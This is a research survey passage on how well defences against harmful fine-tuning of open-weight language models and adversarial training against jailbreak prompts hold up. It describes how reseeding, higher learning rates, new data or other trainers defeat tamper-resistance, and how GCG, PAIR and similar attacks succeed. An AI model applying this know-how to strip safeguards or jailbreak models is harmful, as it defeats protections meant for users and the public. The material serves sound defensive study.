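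Unlike plain safety training, hardening with RepNoise, Booster, TAR, CTRAP or PATCHER requires harmful completions as well as safe ones, so developers have to collect or write examples of the behaviour they want to prevent. Fifty harmful examples were enough for Booster when the attacker's examples came from the same source. A developer who doesn't know what harmful data an attacker will use may need a much broader collection.

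## Does resistance hold against other fine-tuning attacks?

An attacker can use examples or settings that the developer didn't prepare for. Most results in the previous section come from attacks much like the ones used to build the defences, so they provide little evidence of how well a defence works against different attacks. Researchers have since rerun some of those tests with small changes, trained for longer, and tried many attacks on the same model.

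### More of the same attack, or a different one

An attacker can defeat a defence by doing more of what the developer expected or by using a different attack. Only a different attack tests transfer, which is whether robustness trained against one attack also reduces the success of another. The table gives one reasonable way to sort the changes an attacker could make.

| What changes | How to count it | Reason |
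|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | Larger budget | The same training continues for longer |
| Number or share of harmful examples from the same source | Larger budget | Harmful gradients have more influence on the model |
| Learning rate | Mostly a larger budget | Bigger steps move the model further, and trying several rates takes extra runs |
| Random seed | The same attack, repeated | Only chance details change, such as the order of the examples |
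| Training software | The same attack, in principle | Two programs running the same method should give similar results |
| Source of the harmful or harmless examples | New attack | The gradients may point in directions that the defence never met |
| LoRA or full-parameter training | New attack | The attacker can change the weights in different ways |
| Loss function | New attack | The training rewards something else |

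Whether an attack counts as new sometimes depends on the defence. For most defences, raising the harmful share of the training data to 100% is only a stronger version of the same attack, but Antibody's weights stop working because they depend on having harmless examples in the batch.

Repeating an attack also helps the attacker, who can keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

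$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.3$, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time. A developer who runs the attack once will probably see it fail and may conclude that the defence works.

### Rerunning the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests of RepNoise and TAR on the developers' released models. They mostly used attacks that the developers had claimed each defence could resist.

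RepNoise's original code didn't shuffle the training examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, left everything else unchanged and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful attack made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with no defence. The originally reported scores were within the range of the five runs, so they were reproducible, but they reflected only one ordering of the data.

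TAR's developers had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so this test measured knowledge rather than refusals. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, and reported that two of three attacks recovered none of the knowledge and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

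The results also depended on the training software. Both teams of developers had written their own training code. When Qi and colleagues used a standard Hugging Face trainer instead, the attacks generally became more reliable, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The trainers differed in small ways, including which tokens counted towards the loss.

Under some of the original attacks on TAR, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the knowledge, so they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the accuracy every time. TAR may have seemed to work because the attacker's training was unstable, which anyone watching the loss would notice and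 try to fix.

The test score depended on the prompt format, even when the attack stayed the same. An early version of the TAR model scored near 25% when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the question in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the model's whole answer, so the model still had much of the tested knowledge before any fine-tuning. A later version no longer had this problem but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

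Fine-tuning on new, harmless data weakened both defences. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the biology text that its developers had chosen as knowledge to preserve, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The harmless examples didn't contain the dangerous information, so it must still have been in the weights.

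Qi and colleagues also criticise the main table of TAR results for averaging over 28 attacks, 20 of which use the same method on one dataset with different settings. If 27 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one raised it to 65%, the average would be 26.4%, but an attacker could use the one that works.

The developers had limited some of their claims. Rosati and colleagues had warned that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, claims robustness only under the tests "that we consider". TAR's developers also asked for the newer version of their model to be tested, and Qi and colleagues used it for most of their results. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that TAR resists fine-tuning for up to 5,000 steps, while one published abstract of the TAR paper claims only "hundreds of steps".

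### Training for longer

Even a carefully tested defence may fail if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. To isolate this effect, Zloczower and colleagues held the data and loss fixed. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning-based method) to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β.

They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps). They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 other prompts, and capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The developer's data also came from BeaverTails, so the choice of attack data should have favoured the defences.

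All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their scores rose by between 0.022 and 0.520 on the 0-to-1 scale, with an average of 0.372. The count of 72 includes even the smallest rises, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defences made practically no difference to the final scores on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

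Some runs turned out differently. The table shows four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Attacking Llama-2 defended with Vaccine produced a model both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr defended with CTRAP kept 87% of its capability score while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as capability dropped to roughly guessing level, but an attacker could stop training before capability fell that far.

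VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, because harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defence had already reduced the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425, which may account for part of the protection. The attack might also have succeeded with more training.

The experiment doesn't fully separate longer training from more data. Every step in the first epoch introduces new harmful examples, and harmfulness rose during that epoch in most of the defended runs, so the additional examples could explain much of the rise. An attacker with only 100 examples might make slower progress, even with the same number of steps.

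Each run used a single seed, and none used full-parameter training. Zloczower and colleagues adapted the unlearning method from one designed to remove biological knowledge, so its results are weaker evidence about the original method. The six defences did not include RepNoise or TAR. Still, the overall pattern was consistent across four models, so it is unlikely to be due to one particular set-up.

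### Changing the harmful examples

PATCHER, which stores the effect of a simulated attack and reuses it, tests transfer more directly. Because its hardening used BeaverTails data, only attacks with other datasets test whether its resistance transfers.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports attacks with harmful examples from three datasets. The gains below are how many percentage points lower the attack success rate (ASR) was with PATCHER than with plain SFT on refusals.

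| Harmful data in the attack | AdvBench ASR, plain SFT (%) | AdvBench ASR, PATCHER (%) | Gain on AdvBench | Gain on BeaverTails | Gain on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 20.7 | 32.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 13.8 |

On AdvBench, PATCHER keeps most of its gain when the attack uses PKU-SafeRLHF but very little when it uses Toxic-DPO, where the remaining 4.7 points are small compared with the variation between seeds. PKU-SafeRLHF is probably the easier test, because it shares a lead author with BeaverTails and may be similar in content. On the other two sets of test prompts, the gains fall sharply with PKU-SafeRLHF, but PATCHER keeps a modest advantage with Toxic-DPO.

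At least some of PATCHER's protection seems specific to the data it trained on. With the new datasets, its gain on the BeaverTails prompts shrinks by more than half, even though the attack success rate against plain SFT falls from 38.8% to 25.2%. Stronger attacks may explain the AdvBench results, where that rate rises from 56.0% to 76.1%, but they can't explain the smaller gain on BeaverTails.

Four other judge models gave PATCHER a much smaller advantage after the BeaverTails attack than Qwen3-Max did. The paper doesn't report their grades for PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO, so the gains on those attacks may also be smaller than Qwen3-Max's grades suggest.

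### Changing the rest of the attack

In the default test, the attacker used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the simulated attacks. The researchers changed these and other settings one at a time, but still used harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three sets of test prompts.

| Change to the attack | Plain SFT (%) | PATCHER (%) | Gain |
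|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| Harmless examples from Alpaca instead of GSM8K | 48.8 | 42.8 | 6.0 |
| Harmless examples about coding | 48.7 | 36.2 | 12.5 |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3 | 44.7 | 12.6 |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| A different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| Preference training first, weaker version | 40.7 | 42.1 | −1.4 |
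| Preference training first, stronger version | 46.8 | 44.6 | 2.2 |
| LoRA, default learning rate | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| LoRA, five times the learning rate | 67.5 | 61.0 | 6.5 |

The first row averages five seeds, but the others have no error bars, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, PATCHER's gain falls by about half or more with every change in the table.

Most surprisingly, replacing the harmless maths problems with Alpaca's general instructions doubled the attack's success rate against PATCHER, although the harmful examples still came from BeaverTails. The researchers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful question-and-answer data more closely and so interfere more with the safety training. Antibody and Booster had similar trouble with open-ended instructions. A test that mixes harmful examples only with maths or sentiment labels will probably make a defence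 look better than it is.

Doubling the learning rate reduced the average gain from 30.2 to 12.6 points, while changing the harmful data to PKU-SafeRLHF reduced it only to 21.0. A modest increase in the learning rate can therefore weaken a defence more than a new dataset does, so developers can't assume that a defence that handles new data will also withstand stronger training.

Preference training rewards the model for preferring a harmful answer to a refusal. In this test, the PATCHER model still resisted learning the harmful answers but became much less likely to refuse. It had trained only against attacks that imitate harmful completions, so there was no reason to expect it to protect refusals. In another test, the attacker first trained the model away from its own refusals. The shorter version of this attack succeeded more often against PATCHER than against plain SFT (28.1% vs. 21.3%),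 while the longer version succeeded less often (29.9% vs. 36.5%).

The LoRA results show that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. At the default learning rate, even plain SFT kept the attack's success rate at 1.3%. At five times that learning rate, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of prompts with or without PATCHER. The researchers propose simulating attacks with more varied learning rates, optimisers and losses. Training would then include some of the attacks that are now new, but not those that nobody had thought of.

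PATCHER held up better against longer training. As the number of attack steps increased, its advantage over plain SFT stayed about the same, and on average it cut the success rate by 40% to 51%, depending on the test prompts. These results are for a dataset of fixed size. The defence weakened when the dataset grew. Its developers think a larger dataset produces more varied gradients, which take the model in directions the stored attacks didn't cover. This supports the view that in the 72-run experiment, the new examples in the first epoch mattered as well as the extra steps.

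Averaged over the test prompts, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 59% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48% on Qwen3-4B and 40% on Llama-3-8B. The absolute reduction was similar across the three models, at between 26 and 31 percentage points. The relative reduction was smaller on the larger models, but the three models also come from different series, so size may not be the reason.

### Testing many attacks at once

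Tests that change one setting at a time underestimate what an attacker can do, because real attackers can change several and search for the best combination. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran such a search, with 40 trials for each model-attack pair. The benchmark is largely independent of the defences it tests, although one of its researchers, Stephen Casper, also helped develop latent adversarial training, which is among those defences.

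The nine attacks include LoRA and full-parameter training on harmful data, the same two methods on harmless data, harmful training in several languages, and a direct change to the model's internal activations. The other three add jailbreak-like features to the fine-tuning examples. One of these, which sets the model's tendency to be helpful against its safety training, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. But its average StrongREJECT score was 0.84, barely above the 0.82 for ordinary full-parameter training, so an attacker who tunes the settings gains little from a more elaborate method.

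Hossain and colleagues first tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. Only two showed any improvement. CRL, which trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference after malicious attacks (0.85 with or without it). TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Badly formatted answers account for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers account for the rest.

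They then themselves applied seven defences to three models. Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the level of guessing, yet the average harmfulness score still reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

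These small improvements are no larger than some differences between undefended models. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, while its base version averaged 0.84. Part of that gap came from poorer answers to harmful questions rather than more refusals.

The first round used each defence's default settings, which may not have suited the new models, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR. They chose the settings that worked best against a weakened LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. Tuning helped against this weak attack, where Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version scored at least 0.82. Tuning the defences against the stronger attack might give better results.

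TamperBench covers defences that try to preserve refusals, so it doesn't show whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would give longer-lasting protection. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences in independent tests resisted several hundred.

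### What a delay is worth

A defence that withstands several hundred fine-tuning steps could still be useful if it stops some attackers. Qi and colleagues compare defences to safes, which can earn a rating for withstanding an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can understand this limited guarantee. A safe's owner can arrange for guards to arrive within that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model.

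For an open-weight model, the value of a delay therefore depends on how much it costs the attacker. The ten-example attack of 2023 cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even if a defence made a similar attack a thousand times as expensive, the attack would cost less than $200, which might discourage a casual user but not a determined group. One successful attacker can also publish the altered weights, so others don't have to repeat the attack.

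The measured delays are often short. In most of the 72 defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose over about the same range of training as in the undefended runs. The learning rate also kept rising for the first 337 steps, so an attacker planning a short run could probably have made faster early progress.

On a fine-tuning service, however, the provider can limit the number of steps, fix the learning rate and stop the run, so a defence only has to delay the effects of harmful training until the permitted training ends. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B against the weakened attack could therefore be valuable, particularly if a customer has uploaded a few harmful examples by accident. Booster would still need testing on the kinds of data that customers upload, since general instructions weakened several defences and 100 harmless examples undid much of RepNoise.

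Making an open-weight model harder to fine-tune also helps only until another method becomes easier than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can alter its prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

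## Does adversarial training carry over to new kinds of prompt attack?

Developers often respond to prompt attacks with adversarial training, in which they generate attacks on the model and train it to behave well under them. This usually helps against those attacks. But people keep inventing new ones, so much of the method's value depends on whether it also protects against attacks the model wasn't trained on.

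### The objective and a fair test of transfer

For inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{a \in A} \ell\big(\theta;\, a(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $A$ is a set of allowed attacks, each of which alters the input. The inner maximisation looks for the alteration that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation trains the model to give the right answer anyway. For an image classifier, $A$ might contain every way of changing each pixel by a small amount. For a chat model, it might contain every 20-token suffix to a harmful request, and the right answer would be a refusal. The trainer can't check every suffix, so a search algorithm looks for one that makes the harmful answer probable. Developers also train the model on ordinary instructions to keep it useful.

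The objective promises nothing about attacks outside $A$. A fair test of transfer therefore has three parts:

1. Train on some families of attack, and keep other families out of both training and tuning.
2. Attack the trained model with the families left out, at a range of strengths.
3. Compare the result with a model that had no adversarial training, and with one trained directly on the test family.

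Suppose a new attack succeeds 80% of the time on the untrained model, 50% on the model trained against other attacks, and 10% on the model trained against this one. Training against other attacks then reduces the success rate by 30 points, compared with 70 for training against the new attack directly. Without the 10% figure, a reader can't tell whether 30 points is nearly all the improvement achievable or less than half of it.

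### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first ran tests of this kind on image classifiers. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against five types of attack and tested them against 32 attacks of those types at different strengths. Training against strong elastic deformation, which warps the image, generally made networks better at resisting strong warping but worse at resisting every other type of attack.

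The same team built a benchmark of unfamiliar attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). For each attack $A$, a network's score is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}^*(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy at attack strength $\varepsilon_k$ and $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy that training on $A$ itself achieved. A score of 50 means that the network kept half the accuracy that direct training would have given. The range of strengths matters because transfer can look good against weak attacks alone. One network trained on pixel changes seemed to resist mild warping, but stronger warping showed that little robustness had transferred.

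The table shows the results when Kang and colleagues trained networks against the most popular attack of the time, which limits how far any one pixel can change. The six new attacks included warping and artificial fog and snow.

| Pixel limit in training | Score against the training attack | Average score against six new attacks | Accuracy on normal images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7 |
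| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8 |

Moderate training transferred fairly well. As the training attack grew from 4 to 16, the network became more robust to that attack but less robust to the others. A developer who tested only against the training attack would have thought the defence was still improving.

Training against a limit on the total change to the image worked better, averaging 50.7 against the new attacks. That is about halfway between the untrained network and direct training, which mostly scored 80 or higher. One of the six attacks closely resembled the training attack, which may have raised the average.

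For some pairs of attacks, a trade-off between resisting one and resisting the other may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves such a trade-off for an artificial task whose inputs are grids of features. A model can resist small noise on every feature by relying on one particular feature, but a slight shift of the grid can then hide that feature among the others. The model can resist the shift by ignoring every position the feature might move to, but then it can't use the feature to resist the noise. The proof covers only this task, so it doesn't show that the same trade-off exists for prompt attacks on language models.

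### A large test on language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness to one prompt attack transfers to others. They mostly used classifiers, because a program can check their answers. They built the classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, rating film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. An attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

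All three attacks normally append a short string to the text. The simplest, RandomToken, tries random strings. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and BEAST builds it one token at a time without gradients. In each round of adversarial training, the team attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

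They then changed the attack:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with up to 64 search steps | GCG with 128 search steps | Protection held at every model size |
| GCG | BEAST | Protection transferred at every model size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% to below 75%; large models gained less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
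| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No model size transferred reliably |

The first row uses the same attack with a larger budget. The second uses a different attack, BEAST, but it was the weaker one in these experiments, so this was a fairly easy test. Going from training on random strings to resisting GCG is harder, and even the small models gained only a modest part of the protection that training on GCG would have given them.

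Surprisingly, small models gained more from the random strings. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models recognise attacks by simple cues, so seeing many texts with odd endings is enough to help them. Larger models already resist the crudest attacks and need more sophisticated examples to improve further. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. The models also started from different success rates, which makes their improvements hard to compare.

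The last two rows show how narrow the protection can be, since they use the same attack algorithm and differ only in where the string is placed. Large models could resist a string near the end of the text, where it was similar enough to the training attacks, but not one at the start. The test at the start used only one random seed because it took a lot of compute, so its exact figures are uncertain.

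### Model size and computing power

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Larger models learned from fewer adversarial examples, but each example took more compute to process. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 chat models that already had safety training, larger models resisted harmful requests better.

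Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power that each side needs. For a fixed model size, the attacker's compute needed for a 2% success rate grew with the defender's training compute roughly as

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If the exponent $s$ were 0.5, a developer who did four times as much adversarial training would only double the work an attacker has to do. The exponent was even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

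Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, but this projection is based only on classifiers and a few attacks. The experiments also used GCG to find training examples, which takes a lot of compute, so a more efficient method could improve the defender's position.

### Short suffixes and longer ones

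Finding long adversarial suffixes takes more time and memory than finding short ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers can defend against a suffix of length $M$ by training only on suffixes with a length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$.

The proof concerns a one-layer linear transformer, a heavily simplified language model. The model sees $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to another. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and may alter each by a limited amount. For a model trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and tested against $M_{\text{test}}$, the part of the error bound that depends on these lengths is proportional to

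$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

The powers come from two effects. While $M$ is small compared with $N$, the damage an attack can do grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Training against longer attacks makes the model respond less strongly to its examples, with a multiplier that shrinks as $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. Because the error is squared, the multiplier is squared too, which contributes a factor of $1/M_{\text{train}}^4$. If the attack becomes 16 times as long, quadrupling the length of the training attacks keeps this part of the bound the same.

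The result gives only the rate of growth, with an unknown constant of proportionality, so it doesn't imply that training on 10-token attacks is enough to resist 100-token attacks. The bound also has terms that don't depend on either length, so it doesn't guarantee a small total error.

To test the idea on real models, Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked each with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Under GCG, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 13.8 hours on Vicuna-7B, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50 tokens.

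This is transfer within one family of attacks, since the short and long strings come from the same algorithm, sit in the same place and serve the same purpose. The longer string is mainly a stronger version of the training attack. The correlation was less consistent with other suffix attacks. Under BEAST it was 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.26 on Llama-3-8B, which wasn't statistically significant. Two other attacks almost never succeeded after adversarial training, so there was little variation for any formula to explain.

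Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use a suffix. In PAIR, another language model writes the prompts, while DeepInception uses prompts that people designed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for each suffix length used in training.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
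| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on suffixes transferred to these very different prompts, which is more encouraging than Howe and colleagues' result, where classifiers failed when the string moved to the start of the text. But against PAIR, nearly all the benefit came from training on the shortest suffixes, and longer ones didn't consistently add to it. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so differences of several points could be due to chance. The models also became less useful on ordinary instructions. Fu and colleagues didn't report a separate test of over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing unusual prompts more often.

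### Training against changes inside the model

Another approach avoids choosing a particular prompt attack. Latent adversarial training, like Vaccine, trains the model to behave well when its internal activations change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. If $f$ is the part of the network up to some layer and $g$ is the rest, the objective becomes

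$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A real attacker still controls only the input. But many different inputs may cause failures through similar internal changes, which would let a trainer reproduce those changes without finding the inputs. Searching for these changes is also easier than searching for inputs, because activations vary continuously and gradients can guide the search directly. However, some internal changes don't correspond to any possible input, so part of the training may go into resisting attacks that nobody could carry out.

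Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation. With images, they compared it with adversarial training on pixels and tested both against 18 other kinds of attack. Each method gave a range of trade-offs between normal accuracy and robustness, so they measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area 68% more than pixel training did. Most of the networks trained on pixel attacks became more vulnerable to the new attacks.

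Latent training had a much smaller advantage with text. The team trained a model to recognise descriptions of people being injured, then tested it on misleading examples that people had written for an earlier project. Latent training improved the corresponding area by 1.1% more than training on altered word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, but it didn't do better at every trade-off.

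These results are harder to interpret because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and selected one for high accuracy and robustness. If they measured that robustness on the test attacks, those attacks weren't strictly held out. In some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training also made a language model more susceptible to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted earlier.

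Later work changes how the trainer chooses the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version, in which the disturbance is meant to produce particular harmful behaviours rather than any increase in the loss. *Steering Beyond the Support* proposes simulating the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy, because defences built from a fixed set of jailbreaks often fail on new ones.

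### Why changing embeddings can protect against prompts

Continuous adversarial training makes small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request, the vectors that represent its tokens. The trainer finds the changes that make the harmful answer most probable, then trains the model to prefer a refusal. The changed vectors may not match those of any real prompt. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain why this training should help against real prompts.

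They add an embedding matrix to the same kind of simplified transformer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change to an embedding during training, and suppose the attacker alters $M$ of the $N$ examples by at most $\rho$. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, the error under attack is at most of order

$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + 1$$

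A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the first term, so training on altered embeddings reduces the bound for attacks on the input. If $\sigma_{\min} = 1$ and the embedding matrix stays the same, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2 cuts the term by a factor of 8.5.

The formula implies that, with the embedding matrix fixed, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable under attack but useless, and the constant term in the bound allows for its error. The theory therefore explains how training on embeddings can add robustness, but not how to do so without making the model less capable.

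Fu and Wang's experiments show a similar trade-off. They trained six chat models with continuous adversarial training and tested each against six kinds of prompt attack. The table gives results for four of the models. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge model preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's answer, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | GCG success, before → after (%) | PAIR success, before → after (%) | Win rate, before → after (%) |
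|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |

The training used neither GCG nor PAIR, so the robustness transferred across attack methods. Training took only about 16 minutes on Vicuna-7B. Attacks on Mistral rarely succeeded, but its win rate fell so far that it is hard to call the defence a success on that model. Qwen2.5 is a better example because it became much harder to attack and kept most of its usefulness. The paper doesn't include models trained on PAIR, so we can't tell how close the method came to training directly against that attack.

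Fu and Wang propose making the singular values more equal, because the bound is high when some are very large or very small. With this change, Vicuna's win rate after training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in the old one, and the lower weight may explain some of the gain on Vicuna. Changing the strength of the new term made little consistent difference, which is another reason to doubt that the term caused the gain.

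### More examples or more variety

If new attacks mostly recombine tricks from old ones, a developer could prepare for them by training on many tricks instead of collecting more examples of a few. Two results give this idea some support, because more intense training on one family of attacks stopped helping against others. Training on longer suffixes gave no consistent extra protection against PAIR, and training on stronger pixel attacks eventually made image classifiers worse at handling new attacks.

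Adding similar attacks to the training doesn't provide enough variety to help much against new ones. When Kang and colleagues trained on two kinds of pixel attack together, using twice the compute, the average score against new attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. By contrast, training with random mixtures of simple image alterations, which weren't attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on normal images. Training another network on about a billion images, roughly a thousand times the usual number, produced a smaller gain, from 13.4 to 19.0.

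These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on a variety of attacks. The two image networks had different designs, and none of the language-model experiments kept the number of examples fixed while changing the number of attack families. Fu and colleagues suggest training on several attacks because training on GCG alone didn't generalise equally well to all the others. Attack families also need careful definition. In Howe and colleagues' results, models responded differently to a string at the start of a prompt and a string at the end, though a developer might regard both as the same attack.

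### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test uses prompts or attack settings chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence, drop whatever fails and put more effort into whatever works. In Casper and colleagues' experiment, for example, the misleading texts came from people trying to fool earlier classifiers, so the results don't show how the new classifier would do against people trying to fool it. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which adversarially trained classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable even to the method that had produced their training attacks.

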